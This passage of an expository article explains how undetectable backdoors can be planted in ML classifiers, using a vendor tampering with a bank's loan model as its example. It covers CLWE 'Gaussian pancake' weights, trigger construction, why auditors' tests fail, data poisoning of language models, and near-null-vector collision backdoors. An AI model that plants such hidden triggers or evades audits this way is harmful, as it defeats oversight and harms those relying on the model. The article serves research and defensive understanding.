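Snoogle first chooses a backdoor key *s*, a list of N numbers that are mostly zeros. It then draws each vector *a* from a special distribution instead of the bell curve. This distribution guarantees that ⟨*a*, *s*⟩ is very close to a half-integer, such as 0.5, 3.5 or −1.5. Steps 2 to 4 are unchanged. To activate the backdoor, Snoogle adds the key to the input, so *x′* = *x* + *s*.

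For a single feature, this gives

cos(2π(⟨*a*, *x* + *s*⟩ + *b*)) = cos(2π(⟨*a*, *x*⟩ + *b*) + 2π⟨*a*, *s*⟩).

If ⟨*a*, *s*⟩ = *j* + ½ for some whole number *j*, the last term equals 2π*j* + π, an odd multiple of π. Shifting a cosine by an odd multiple of π reverses its sign, so φ(*x* + *s*) = −φ(*x*).

A feature whose phase on some application is 0.10 has the value cos(2π × 0.10), or about 0.81. If ⟨*a*, *s*⟩ = 3.5, adding the key moves the total to 3.60, and cos(2π × 3.60) is about −0.81. A second feature might have a phase of 0.70 and an inner product of −1.5, so its value goes from about −0.31 to 0.31. With final weights of 0.6 and 0.8, the score from these two features changes from 0.24 to −0.24. With a thousand features, every term in the sum still changes sign, so the sum does too, and a refusal becomes an approval.

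This argument doesn't depend on the final weights, so Snoogle doesn't need to know how the training will turn out, and the bank could retrain the final layer from scratch without disturbing the backdoor. In an honest classifier, by contrast, ⟨*a*, *s*⟩ could be anything. Adding *s* would shift each phase by its own random amount, and the new score would be almost unrelated to the old one.

### How large the change is

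Snoogle chooses a whole number c that controls how many entries of the input the key alters. For an input of N numbers, the key has N^(1/c) non-zero entries and a length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of 2N^(1/(2c)). With N = 10,000 and c = 2, the key alters 100 entries and has length 20. If Snoogle spread the change evenly, each altered entry would move by 2.

Whether a change of 2 is small depends on the input's scale. Nobody would notice it on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, but it would be impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. The construction also needs inputs that can take any numerical value, as Collins and colleagues point out in their paper on implementing it, so fields such as occupation or marital status on a loan form don't qualify.

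A larger c makes the key shorter. With c = 4, Snoogle would alter only 10 of the 10,000 entries, by a total length of about 6.3. But the proof of undetectability would then depend on a problem in 10 dimensions instead of 100, and 10-dimensional problems are usually easy to solve. The other 9,990 entries contribute to the guarantee only by concealing which 10 matter.

### Gaussian pancakes

The argument now depends on whether the special vectors look like ordinary ones. They come from a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), which *Continuous LWE* (Bruna, Regev and colleagues, 2020) adapted from a standard problem in cryptography.

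The standard problem, Learning With Errors, is to find a secret list of whole numbers from many equations about it. Each equation gives random coefficients and the resulting total, but the total wraps around like the hours on a clock and contains a small error. Without the errors, anyone could recover the secret with school algebra. The errors seem to make this infeasible, because combining equations also combines their errors.

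Bruna and colleagues replaced the whole numbers with continuous ones. Each sample consists of a vector *y* of k numbers from the bell curve, together with

z = γ⟨*y*, *u*⟩ + *e* (mod 1),

where *u* is a secret direction (a vector of length 1), γ is a fixed multiplier, *e* is a small random error and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The challenge is to tell such samples from fakes in which z is just a random number between 0 and 1.

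Snoogle can build the backdoor from these samples by keeping only those in which z is close to ½, then discarding z. In every sample that remains, the inner product of *y* with γ*u* is close to a half-integer. If Snoogle sets the non-zero part of its key to γ*u*, these are the vectors it needs. Bruna and colleagues had performed the same step for values of z near 0, and Goldwasser and colleagues moved the target to ½. The step takes little computation, since even a narrow window around the target retains a reasonable share of the samples.

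Plotted as points in space, ordinary Gaussian vectors form a round, smooth cloud. The special vectors form a cloud with the same overall shape, but cut into thin parallel layers stacked along the secret direction, which is why people call them "Gaussian pancakes". With 100 dimensions and γ = 20, the layers are 1/20 = 0.05 apart, so about a hundred fit into the main part of the cloud.

An auditor who looked along the secret direction would notice the layers at once. But if the auditor's direction is off by even three degrees, each point appears shifted by a random amount about as large as the gap between layers, and the pattern vanishes. In 100 dimensions, the probability that a randomly chosen direction is within three degrees of the secret one is far below one in 10¹⁰⁰. The auditor also has no obvious way to get closer step by step, because the pattern is no more visible from thirty degrees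 away than from eighty.

The most natural attack is to calculate how strongly the entries of the vectors vary together. Bruna and colleagues found that this works in principle, but takes time that grows exponentially with γ². When γ is small, the layers are far apart and the attack is practical. This is why their hardness result requires γ to be at least 2√k, and why Snoogle's key has length γ. A shorter key would be less conspicuous in the input but easier to find in the weights.

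Snoogle also has to make the inner products slightly inexact. If every inner product were exactly a half-integer, the backdoor would work perfectly, but an auditor could recover the key with the LLL algorithm, a standard method for finding fairly short vectors in a lattice. Bruna and colleagues show that LLL also succeeds when the errors are exponentially small.

None of this would stop an auditor with unlimited computing power, who could try every direction. Bruna and colleagues prove that even the distribution of a single special vector is at a total variation distance of more than ½ from the bell curve. The two collections of models are very different here, unlike in the backdoor that Bogdanov and colleagues built later, where they are nearly the same. Only the amount of computation the search requires protects Snoogle.

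### Why cryptographers believe the problem is hard

Bruna and colleagues support their problem with a reduction from lattice problems. The central idea is fairly simple. Suppose you have a point *t* that lies near a lattice, and you want to find the lattice point *p* closest to it. Write *t* = *p* + *r*, where *r* is the small unknown gap. Every lattice has a companion, its dual, whose vectors have whole-number inner products with all the points of the original lattice. If *y* is a vector from the dual, then

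⟨*y*, *t*⟩ = ⟨*y*, *p*⟩ + ⟨*y*, *r*⟩,

and ⟨*y*, *p*⟩ is a whole number. It disappears when you keep only the fractional part, which leaves a quantity that depends on *r* alone. With some added noise, many such pairs of *y* and fractional part become CLWE samples whose secret is *r*. Anyone who can solve CLWE can therefore find *r*, and with it the closest lattice point. Bruna and colleagues repeat this procedure, with a quantum computation in each round, until it produces short vectors of the lattice.

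The reduction works for every lattice, including the hardest ones, so a detector that succeeded on typical pancakes would lead to a quantum algorithm for lattice problems that no one has yet solved efficiently. Most problems about random objects have weaker evidence of hardness.

Because the reduction includes a quantum step, Goldwasser and colleagues have to assume that even quantum computers can't solve the lattice problems. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) converts ordinary Learning With Errors directly into the continuous version, which gives a reduction from lattice problems that needs no quantum computer. *Cryptographic Hardness of Score Estimation* (2024) lists later work by others on the same foundation, including public-key encryption schemes based on Gaussian pancakes and proofs that certain learning tasks are infeasible. An efficient method for detecting Gaussian pancakes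 would break those schemes and remove the assumption behind those proofs.

There is also some evidence that doesn't depend on lattices. Many statistical methods learn about a distribution only through averages of some quantity over the samples. Bruna and colleagues prove that any such method needs either more than a polynomial number of averages or unrealistic precision to find the pancakes. This result covers a large share of the tools a data analyst would normally try, but not LLL.

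### From a detector to a lattice solver

The proof of undetectability is by contradiction. Suppose an auditor has a program that reads a classifier and prints "backdoored" or "honest", with an advantage of 0.03 over guessing. Suppose a mathematician has a batch of vectors and wants to know whether they were drawn from the pancake distribution or an ordinary Gaussian. She can use the auditor's program to find out.

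She picks k random positions out of N, writes the entries of each vector into those positions and fills the rest with fresh numbers from the bell curve. Then she uses the padded vectors as the first layer of a classifier, draws the offsets, trains the final layer in the usual way and runs the auditor's program on the result. This procedure is honest training if her vectors were ordinary and exactly what Snoogle does if they were pancakes. The program therefore tells the two kinds of vector apart with the same advantage of 0.03, which contradicts the hardness of CLWE once k is large enough.

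The mathematician can use any program that runs in feasible time, however it works. It might calculate gradients, study activations, retrain the final layer, apply a weight-analysis detector trained on thousands of clean and backdoored examples, or use a method that nobody has invented yet. Seeing several classifiers with the same key doesn't help the auditor, because CLWE remains hard for any polynomial number of samples. Goldwasser and colleagues note that spectral signatures, a method that finds poisoned examples by their unusual representations, could succeed here only by solving a lattice problem.

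Like all such proofs, this one describes what happens as k grows, so it doesn't establish that 100 dimensions are enough. For a rough comparison, the lattice-based encryption that the US government standardised in 2024 uses secrets of at least 512 numbers. With c = 2, a key with 512 non-zero entries would require an input of about 262,000 numbers, more than a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph contains. Snoogle could use a less sparse key, but would then have to alter a larger share of each input.

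### Honest data, honest code, dishonest randomness

Snoogle can disclose a great deal to an auditor without revealing this backdoor. The training data are the bank's own, with no labels altered. The training code can be the published algorithm, line for line, except for the source of its random numbers. The final weights are what the stated procedure produces from that first layer, so an auditor who repeats step 4 will get the same weights. The architecture is the one the bank specified.

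Showing the auditor the random numbers doesn't help either. They are the vectors and offsets from step 1, and the vectors are already in the network as its first-layer weights. An auditor with white-box access has therefore seen them, but can't feasibly tell whether they came from the bell curve or from Snoogle's distribution. Even a mathematical proof that Snoogle ran the right algorithm on the right data wouldn't reveal the tampering, unless the proof also covered where the random numbers came from or the bank supplied them itself.

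Cryptographers have met this problem before. In 1997, Adam Young and Moti Yung described how a designer could use cryptography to hide a backdoor inside a cryptographic system. In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out that a random number generator in a US government standard could contain such a backdoor. Its output looked random, but whoever had chosen its constants might be able to predict it. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 greatly increased the suspicion. Snoogle's vectors similarly look random to everyone except their author, who knows what else they are.

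The same approach should work beyond this one method. Goldwasser and colleagues describe it as a template: take a training algorithm that relies on random features, then look for a second distribution that nobody can feasibly distinguish from the features' original one and that comes with a secret way of controlling them. They call their result a proof of concept. Most neural networks also start from random weights, but training then adjusts every layer, and the proof doesn't cover that.

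### The margin, and the trouble with being seen

The change of sign is only approximate, because the inner products can't be exact half-integers. If ⟨*a*, *s*⟩ were 3.49 instead of 3.5, the feature in the earlier example would go from 0.81 to −0.84. Such errors can add up over many features. If each inner product is within τ of a half-integer, the total error in the score is at most a constant times τ√m. An application whose score was already almost zero might therefore keep its old answer.

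Goldwasser and colleagues deal with this by assuming a margin, meaning a minimum distance between scores and zero. They assume that the final weights have a total length of 1 and that the score of every valid input is at least 1/m^q in size for some fixed q. Snoogle can then choose τ small enough for the errors not to matter. If the assumption holds only for some inputs, the backdoor still works on those. The researchers find it ironic that they need the assumption, since the inputs it excludes, those very close to the border, are the ones that anybody can flip with ordinary methods for finding adversarial examples.

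A more serious weakness is that the same trigger, *s*, works on every application. Anyone who sees an application before and after Snoogle's treatment can subtract one from the other to obtain *s*, so the first customer could start a rival business. With the signature backdoor, customers could study any number of purchased applications without learning to make another. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor could have this property and also resist white-box inspection.

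The bank could also benefit from a leak. If it keeps its records, it may notice that a man it refused on Monday got his loan on Tuesday with slightly different figures. It can then subtract one application from the other and calculate the inner product of the difference with each first-layer vector. In a classifier without hidden control, the fractional parts would be scattered evenly between 0 and 1. If all thousand lie close to ½, there is no innocent explanation. An auditor who couldn't find the key can confirm it in a fraction of a second once somebody provides it.

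Collins and colleagues raise the related possibility that, because Snoogle adds the same vector every time, a bank that stores its inputs might find one offset recurring between otherwise unrelated pairs of applications. The proof covers only the classifier, not the record of inputs submitted to it. How easy the search would be depends on whether the bank also has the original versions of the altered applications, and nobody appears to have tried it.

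The proof also leaves open how useful the key is. It shows only that the key exists and that nobody can detect it. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that someone without the key can efficiently do better than its owner at producing adversarial examples.

### A second version, for ReLU networks

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch another backdoor for networks whose units are ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. ReLUs are far more common in practice than cosines. The honest algorithm draws random vectors *a* from the bell curve, calculates max(0, ⟨*a*, *x*⟩) for each, and approves the input *x* if the average exceeds a threshold. Only the threshold depends on the training data.

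Snoogle again tampers with the random vectors. It picks a secret direction ν with only a few nonzero entries out of N, and draws vectors whose variance is 1 + θ along ν, for a small θ, and 1 along every direction perpendicular to ν. To activate the backdoor, Snoogle adds a multiple λν to the input. This spreads the inner products more widely, and because the ReLUs set the negative ones to zero, the average of their outputs goes up. The backdoor can therefore turn a refusal into an approval but not the reverse.

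Detecting the tampering means solving a problem called sparse PCA. Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the directions along which data vary most, and it easily finds a direction with a lot of extra variance. When the extra variance is small and involves few entries, PCA can't distinguish it from chance patterns in the data. Testing every possible set of entries could still find it, but there are far too many sets to check.

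The evidence that no shortcut exists comes from another problem, planted clique. Imagine a party of 10,000 guests where any two people know each other with probability one half. The largest group of mutual acquaintances will have about 20 members. Now the host secretly introduces 40 guests to one another. A group that large could hardly arise by chance, yet nobody knows a feasible way to detect it reliably. The known methods work when the group has roughly √10,000 = 100 members or more, and the planted clique conjecture holds that no feasible method does substantially better. Researchers have shown that an efficient detector for sparse PCA would refute the conjecture.

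This support is weaker than the cosine version's. The conjecture concerns random graphs, without any reduction from the hardest cases, and no widely used encryption depends on it. The guarantee is also weaker. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, which relies on sparse PCA for a different backdoor, shows only that the advantage of any feasible test tends to zero. The usual cryptographic definition is stricter and requires the advantage to be negligible.

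Suppose an auditor takes a network with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 features, squares all 100 million first-layer weights and adds them up. Without a backdoor, the total is about 100 million, with a standard deviation of about 14,000. A backdoor that adds variance of θ = 0.1 along the secret direction raises the total by about 1,000. If the auditor calls a network backdoored whenever the total is above 100 million, the test has an advantage of nearly 0.03, which is no help to a bank with one classifier but could help a regulator with thousands from the same supplier. With θ = 1 the advantage would be about 0.26, even in a much larger network with as many features as inputs. So θ has to shrink as the network grows for the backdoor to stay undetectable, although Goldwasser and colleagues state their result for any bounded θ.

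A small θ makes the trigger large. The proof assumes inputs of length 1 and requires λ to be greater than 1/θ, so with θ = 0.1 Snoogle would have to add a vector more than ten times as long as the input, though confined to a few entries. At that size the secret direction ν hardly matters, since adding a vector of length 10 raises the average from about 0.4 to 4.2 along ν and to 4.0 in almost any other direction. The honest network is also a poor classifier, because it gives nearly the same average to every input of length 1.

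In the published version of their paper, Goldwasser and colleagues call this construction preliminary. It is mainly useful for showing that the recipe doesn't depend on cosines or lattices. It is a much less convincing threat to a real bank than the version with cosines.

### Building the backdoor in Python

Four years later, in September 2026, Collins and colleagues at Old Dominion University and a US government laboratory published the first detailed attempt to build the cosine version. They implemented it with numpy and scipy, free Python libraries that most data scientists already use, to find out whether planting the backdoor takes specialised cryptographic software.

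The team wrote two samplers for the difficult part, drawing the special vectors. The rejection sampler follows the definition. It draws an ordinary vector, adds a small error to its inner product with the key, and keeps the vector only if the result falls within τ of a half-integer. In a typical run it discarded about four out of five vectors, and 96% of those it kept met the team's criterion for being close to a half-integer. The exact sampler uses a formula for the shape of the pancakes. It picks a layer at random with the right probabilities, then a position within it, and draws the components in the remaining directions from the bell curve. It discards no vectors, and all the vectors it produced met the criterion.

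The main experiment used inputs of 64 numbers, a key with 10 non-zero entries, 1,200 features and 6,000 training examples. The backdoored classifier was right 68.8% of the time and a clean one 68.4%, so the backdoor did not reduce accuracy, although neither classifier was very good. Adding the real key changed 86.9% of the answers, compared with 48.9% for a fake key of the same kind. The lower figure is what one would expect if a fake key scrambles the phases and makes the answer random.

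According to the proof, the real key will change every answer. Collins and colleagues traced the shortfall to τ. Their program had set τ to 1/10, the loosest value the theory seemed to permit, which makes τ√m about 3.5, much too large. When they tightened τ to 1/1,000, the real key changed 99.8% of answers with the rejection sampler and 99.9% with the exact one, while the fake key still changed about half. The tighter setting can make the rejection sampler very slow, because with keys of 32 entries or more it would have to draw tens of millions of vectors to find 1,200 good ones.

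They then looked for differences between the backdoored classifier and a clean one. Most of their tests produce a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if neither classifier had a backdoor. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as a sign that something is wrong.

| Test | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | Whether the first-layer weights follow the bell curve | p = 0.394 |
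| Shapiro–Wilk | The same, with a different measure of fit | p = 0.178 |
| Marchenko–Pastur | Whether the weights vary unusually strongly in some direction | No such direction |
| Scores | Whether both classifiers give a similar range of scores | p = 0.081 |
| Base rate | Whether both put a similar share of inputs in each category | p = 0.737 |
| Margins | Whether scores are distributed similarly around the border, after rescaling | p = 0.306 |

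None of the tests detected the backdoor, even after the team tightened τ. Collins and colleagues also repeated one test of the weights and one of the outputs for ten combinations of sizes, with up to 128 inputs and keys of up to 40 entries. The lowest p-value was 0.076. They had expected the backdoor to become easier to detect as the key involved a larger share of the input, but found no such trend. The proof suggests the opposite, since its guarantee gets stronger as the number of non-zero entries in the key increases.

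These results are good evidence that the backdoor works, that an attacker needs no unusual tools, and that a bank's data scientists wouldn't notice it with the checks they would probably run first. They are much weaker evidence that the backdoor is undetectable, because the pancakes are visible only from the secret direction and none of the six tests searches for that direction. A backdoored model would pass tests like these even if the key were easy to find by other means.

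Collins and colleagues compared two clean classifiers to check that their tests were sensitive enough, and again found no differences. That comparison can only show whether the tests raise false alarms. To learn whether the tests can catch a backdoor, they would have to try them on a classifier with a flaw the tests should detect, such as pancakes with a very short key, whose layers are far enough apart to distort the overall spread of the weights.

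Collins and colleagues say that they did not test the hardness of CLWE and that they chose their sizes for convenience. A secret with 10 or even 40 entries is tiny by cryptographic standards, and a determined attacker might well recover it. Nobody has yet published the experiment that would help an auditor most, which is to run the best lattice algorithms against backdoored classifiers of increasing size and record the size at which the algorithms stop finding the key.

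## Whether the hidden key gives its holder power that others lack

Failing to find a backdoor key matters less if other people can get the same results without it. Ordinary classifiers have adversarial examples that nobody planted, so anyone who searches patiently can turn some refusals into approvals. So a backdoor adds to the bank's risk only if its holder can do something others can't.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, looked for backdoor triggers in 56 normally trained models from the internet. They found 315 that worked much like planted ones, while scanners designed for planted backdoors detected at most 65. Most of the 20 known kinds of planted backdoor had a natural counterpart. Tao and colleagues consider the natural ones just as dangerous, because an attacker can exploit both equally well.

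There is also a geometric reason to expect such weaknesses, which Choi and Wu (2026), in *Backdoors in ML Models*, wrote up from a lecture by Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of the four researchers behind the 2022 proofs. Suppose an application consists of 10,000 yes-or-no answers, every combination is equally likely, and the classifier is wrong about 1% of them. The share of applications that lie within b changed answers of a mistake is then at least

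1 − e^(−b²/10,000) / 0.01.

For b = 300 this is about 98.8%, so nearly every application is at most 300 changed answers, or 3% of the total, away from one that the classifier gets wrong. The argument assumes that the answers are independent, which isn't true of real applications. It also shows that mistakes are nearby but not that anyone can find them. Goldwasser and colleagues cite earlier work that built classifiers whose nearby mistakes no efficient attacker can find. In ordinary networks, however, attackers usually find such mistakes by following the gradient.

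Goldwasser and colleagues anticipated the objection. They noted that honest training might produce no adversarial examples at all, and argued that using a backdoor takes a secret, whereas anyone might exploit a natural weakness. They also argued that the trigger is much smaller than a natural adversarial example. For an input of N numbers, they put the trigger's size at about N^ε, where ε is a small constant that the trainer chooses, and the natural example's at about √N. The claims about secrecy and size are wrong for the cosine backdoor, which hides its key in the random first-layer weights.

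### Beating the cosine backdoor without its key

Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn noticed that people without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples against this backdoor than the key provides. Bogdanov and colleagues credit them in a footnote but don't describe the method. A rough calculation still shows the size of the gap.

In the earlier example, inputs have 10,000 numbers and the key has length 20. Adding the key changes each inner product ⟨*a*, *x*⟩ by about 20, which moves the phase of each feature through about twenty full turns. The backdoor works because every phase ends up half a turn from where it started. An attacker who only wants to flip the answer doesn't need that precision. Adding a random vector of length 1 moves each phase by around one turn, which is enough to scramble all the features, and the answer then flips about half the time. Five random vectors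 have about a 97% chance of including one that works, and each is a twentieth of the key's length. The attacker needs only a handful of queries and no weights. The fake keys that Collins and colleagues tried changed about half of all answers, which is consistent with this explanation.

An attacker with the weights can alter an application far less than the key does and still change the classifier's answer. If the final weights have a total length of 1, the gradient of the score has a length of roughly 440, so an application with a score of 0.7 needs to move by less than 0.002 in the right direction to change its answer. The key is about ten thousand times longer than that. Snoogle can't fix this by choosing a much shorter key, because the hardness proof requires a long one. The comparison with √N was also misleading, because the geometric argument shows that a mistake exists within roughly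 that distance but doesn't rule out a much closer one.

The key still has some practical value because the same addition works on every application without any search, and a buyer can use it without seeing the classifier. But Snoogle doesn't need a backdoor to sell its profile-cleaning service. It can train the classifier honestly, keep a copy, and search the copy for a small change whenever a customer pays. If the classifier is as fragile as this one, proving that Snoogle planted nothing would give the bank almost no protection.

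An attack that works without the key also reveals little about whether there is a key. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes an altered picture of a cat that a backdoored classifier labels a dog. The change may have activated the backdoor, or it may have exploited the features by which the classifier recognises real dogs. The planted region is far from most inputs, so an auditor who searches near those inputs and finds nothing can't conclude that there is no backdoor.

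### Poisoned data gives no lasting advantage

A backdoor planted through poisoned data doesn't give its owner exclusive control either, at least once someone else has seen enough examples of it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who labels training examples according to a hidden rule for which inputs are triggers. The model has to learn the rule from those labels, so anyone else with the same number of labelled examples can learn it by running the same training procedure. A rule too hard for outsiders to learn this way would also be too hard for the model, and the backdoor wouldn't work.

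Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion weights. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, the attacker succeeded more often with more examples, and the defender became better able to reconstruct the rule. When learning the rule meant solving a problem closely related to Learning With Errors, both stayed at chance.

The proof assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers, which the bank is unlikely to have before it has caught some fraudsters. It also concerns reconstructing the rule rather than detecting that a backdoor exists, and it does not cover backdoors that a trainer plants through the weights or the random numbers, such as the signature backdoor.

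Seeing inputs that trigger the signature backdoor doesn't help anyone make more of them, but people without the signing key can still change the classifier's answers with ordinary adversarial examples. The key holder's power would be exclusive only if the original classifier had no adversarial examples, since then nobody else could change any of its answers.

### Different inputs with the same output

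In July 2026 Bogdanov and colleagues published a backdoor that an auditor can't reliably find in the weights and whose key provably lets its holder do something that others can't. To get both, they changed the kind of control that the key gives. The holder can make a comparatively large change to an input with almost no effect on the output, rather than a small change with a large effect. They call the original and changed inputs, *x* and *x′*, a collision.

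Collisions matter most for networks that produce embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an input, and similar inputs are supposed to get similar lists. A service that blocks known illegal pictures, for example, might compare each upload's embedding with those on a blocklist. Someone who could produce collisions at will might make an innocent picture match a banned one.

The holder of the key produces a collision by adding a fixed vector *z* to any input. To measure how much this is worth, Bogdanov and colleagues define the *backdoor strength* as

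(the smallest distance between outputs that an outsider can feasibly achieve) / (the largest distance between the outputs for *x* and *x* + *z*).

Outsiders have all the weights and may choose any two different inputs. If they can't get the two outputs closer than 0.1, while the key holder can always get them within 0.0001, the strength is the ratio of those distances, 1,000. At a strength of 1 or less, the key gives its holder no advantage.

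The result applies to networks that satisfy three constraints:

1. The first layer multiplies the n numbers in the input by a matrix *A* with m rows and n columns, where m is smaller than n. Its entries come from the bell curve, and training never changes them.
2. The later layers can stretch or shrink distances only within fixed limits. They can't merge two different first-layer outputs or pull two nearly identical ones far apart.
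3. The inputs are whole numbers from a bounded range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

A random first layer of this kind is a reasonable design because it can shorten the network's inputs without losing much information. William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss proved in 1984 that multiplying by a random matrix roughly preserves the distances within any small set of points. The limits on the later layers rule out the ordinary ReLU but allow the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small number such as 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero. Bogdanov and colleagues need these limits so that any collision an outsider finds must already occur in the first layer.

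The restriction to whole numbers is there because collisions would otherwise be easy to find. Since *A* has more columns than rows, *Az* = 0 has more unknowns than equations, so anyone can find a non-zero solution with standard algebra. Adding that solution to an input leaves the output unchanged. Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*, point out that allowing only small entries doesn't prevent this, because one can shrink the solution. Allowing only whole numbers doesn't prevent it either, because one can scale the solution up until rounding hardly matters. The problem seems to become hard only when the entries must be both whole and small.

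### Planting a near-null vector

Snoogle plants the backdoor by choosing *z* before it chooses the matrix:

1. Choose each of the n entries of *z* to be +1 or −1 at random.
2. For each row *a* of the matrix, pick a number close to zero, then draw *a* from the bell curve on the condition that ⟨*a*, *z*⟩ equals that number.
3. Train the other layers in the usual way.

The vector *z* is a near-null vector, meaning that *Az* is almost zero. Since *A*(*x* + *z*) = *Ax* + *Az*, adding *z* barely changes the first layer's output, and the later layers can't magnify the difference by much.

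In an ordinary random matrix, ⟨*a*, *z*⟩ typically has a size of about √n. Snoogle makes it at most κ√n, where κ is a small number. Some ordinary matrices also contain vectors that satisfy this condition, and counting them shows how well the backdoor is hidden. There are 2ⁿ vectors made up of +1s and −1s. Each satisfies the condition for one row with a probability of about 0.8κ, so the average number that satisfy it for all m rows is

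2ⁿ × (0.8κ)ᵐ.

With 100 columns, 10 rows and κ = 0.002, an honestly drawn matrix contains about 140 such vectors on average, even though nobody put them there.

Snoogle could have produced a given matrix from any of its near-null vectors. Compared with honest drawing, Snoogle's procedure therefore doubles the probability of a matrix with 280 such vectors relative to one with 140. If every matrix had the same number, the two procedures would produce the same distribution. The total variation distance between them is half the average relative deviation of the count from its mean. If the counts typically differ from the mean by 10%, the distance is at most 0.05.

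Most of the proof consists of showing that the counts vary little. In the hash functions that cryptographers build, similar counts hardly vary because the underlying arithmetic is so symmetrical. Ordinary real-number arithmetic lacks this symmetry, and the outputs for two different vectors are slightly correlated. Bogdanov and colleagues found that most of the variation comes from the enormous number of pairs of vectors that are almost perpendicular, though each pair has very little effect. For large m, the resulting distance is about √(m/n), apart from a logarithmic factor.

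An auditor can quickly exploit some of this difference by adding up the squared weights and calling the network backdoored if the total is low. Even unlimited computing power could hardly improve on this test. It works because forcing ⟨*a*, *z*⟩ to be almost zero removes one of the n directions in which each row can vary, which lowers the expected total from mn to about mn − m.

### What the theorem guarantees

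The main result, Theorem 7, says that anyone with an efficient way of training networks that satisfy the three constraints can turn it into an efficient way of training backdoored ones. Two bounds hold:

- The total variation distance between the honest and backdoored networks is at most Õ(√(m/n)).
- The backdoor strength is at least Ω̃(2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · β)).

The symbols Õ and Ω̃ mean "at most about" and "at least about", ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. β measures how much the later layers can distort distances. The theorem describes what happens as n grows, with m growing more slowly.

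Suppose a ten-layer network compresses 10,000 numbers into 100 and uses leaky ReLUs that multiply negative numbers by 0.01. Then 2^(n/m) is about 10³⁰ and √(nm) is 1,000. Each layer of leaky ReLUs can shrink some distances by a factor of 100 while leaving others unchanged, so β could reach 10²⁰ even if the layers cause no other distortion. This gives a strength of about ten million and a distance of about 0.1, ignoring the hidden factors. Heavy compression helps Snoogle by making the key stronger and the tampering harder to detect.

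The first bound needs no cryptographic assumption. The second depends on how close outsiders can get to a near-null vector, and the evidence that they can't get very close comes largely from Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*. They show that an efficient method for finding near-null vectors would also find short vectors in any lattice:

1. Scatter random points widely over the lattice, and note where each one falls within the lattice's repeating cell. These positions look completely random, whatever the lattice.
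2. Use the positions as the columns of a matrix, and ask the method for a combination of +1s and −1s that makes the columns nearly cancel.
3. Apply the same combination to the original points. The result lies close to the origin and is almost a lattice point, and a small correction turns it into a short lattice vector.

If somebody solved lattice problems efficiently, auditors could detect the cosine backdoor. The near-null backdoor would stay as well hidden as before, but outsiders might be able to produce collisions as good as the key holder's, in which case the key would give no advantage.

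### What Snoogle hides is what it knows

Honest networks of the same design contain near-null vectors too, and the only difference is that Snoogle knows one.

The hidden key can be compared to the two prime factors of a large number. The primes exist whether or not the person who published the number knows them. Someone who multiplied two primes to get the number knows both, while someone who came across the number may have no feasible way to find them. Studying the number won't show how the publisher got it.

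An auditor with unlimited computing power could find the cosine backdoor but would learn little from this matrix. In the example above, the auditor could list all 140 or so near-null vectors, but each would be equally likely to be Snoogle's, and an honestly drawn matrix would give a similar list. The training data and the code for the remaining layers don't help either, because they are the same whether or not the matrix has a backdoor. The bank could avoid the problem by drawing the first layer itself, since Snoogle would then be no better than anyone else at finding a near-null vector.

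Bogdanov and colleagues suggest a legitimate use for the same secret. A company could plant a near-null vector *z* in its own network and later reveal it to prove that it trained the network. Anyone could check the claim by querying the network on *z* and on an input of all zeros and seeing whether the outputs are almost identical. This works only once, because the vector is then public. To prove ownership repeatedly, the company would need a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that someone knows a secret without revealing it. An attacker has the same problem as with the cosine backdoor, because anyone who has a single altered input and its original can recover *z*.

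### The experiments

Bogdanov and colleagues built a small embedding network for Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. Each picture has 784 pixels, which the frozen first layer compresses into 256 numbers. A simple classifier using the embeddings was right about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models, so the three constraints still allow useful learning. When the team added a scaled-up *z* to a picture of an ankle boot, the altered picture's embedding was much closer to the original's than another boot's embedding was.

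This shows that the mechanism works, but the failure isn't very alarming. The altered picture is still the same boot with random speckles, and a good network arguably should give it nearly the same embedding.

The theorem also guarantees very little for a network of this shape. With m = 256 and n = 784, √(m/n) is about 0.57. Even ignoring the unknown constant, which could weaken the bound further, that would allow an auditor's test to be right nearly 80% of the time when half the networks have backdoors. The sum-of-squares test should have an advantage of about 0.16, which would make it right 58% of the time. The guaranteed strength is only about 0.02 even before dividing by β, because 2^(n/m) is about 8 and √(nm) is 448.

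The key would be weak at this size if Snoogle stayed within the range where honest matrices also contain near-null vectors. Such a vector would change the first layer's output by a distance of at least about 39, while changing one pixel by one brightness level changes it by only about 16. The definition of strength counts any two different inputs, however similar, so an outsider could beat the key with that one-pixel change. Bogdanov and colleagues mention an alternative definition that divides by the distance between the inputs, and the key would do better under it. The lattice proof doesn't cover this case either, because Vafa and Vaikuntanathan need the number of columns to grow much faster than the number of rows.

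The paper also reports a backdoor strength of roughly one billion, but that figure comes from separate tests on single matrices with 100 columns. The team planted a near-null vector in each matrix and compared it with the best results of three methods that don't use the key. The table gives the size of the output each vector produces, where smaller is better.

| Rows | Planted vector | Change one input entry | Choose entries one at a time | Round an exact solution |
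|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The best competing result is about 190 million to 390 million times larger than the planted vector's. How much this matters depends on what the outputs are for. A matching system that treated any distance below 0.2 as a match would accept results from both the second method and the planted vector, so the extra precision would give the key's holder no advantage.

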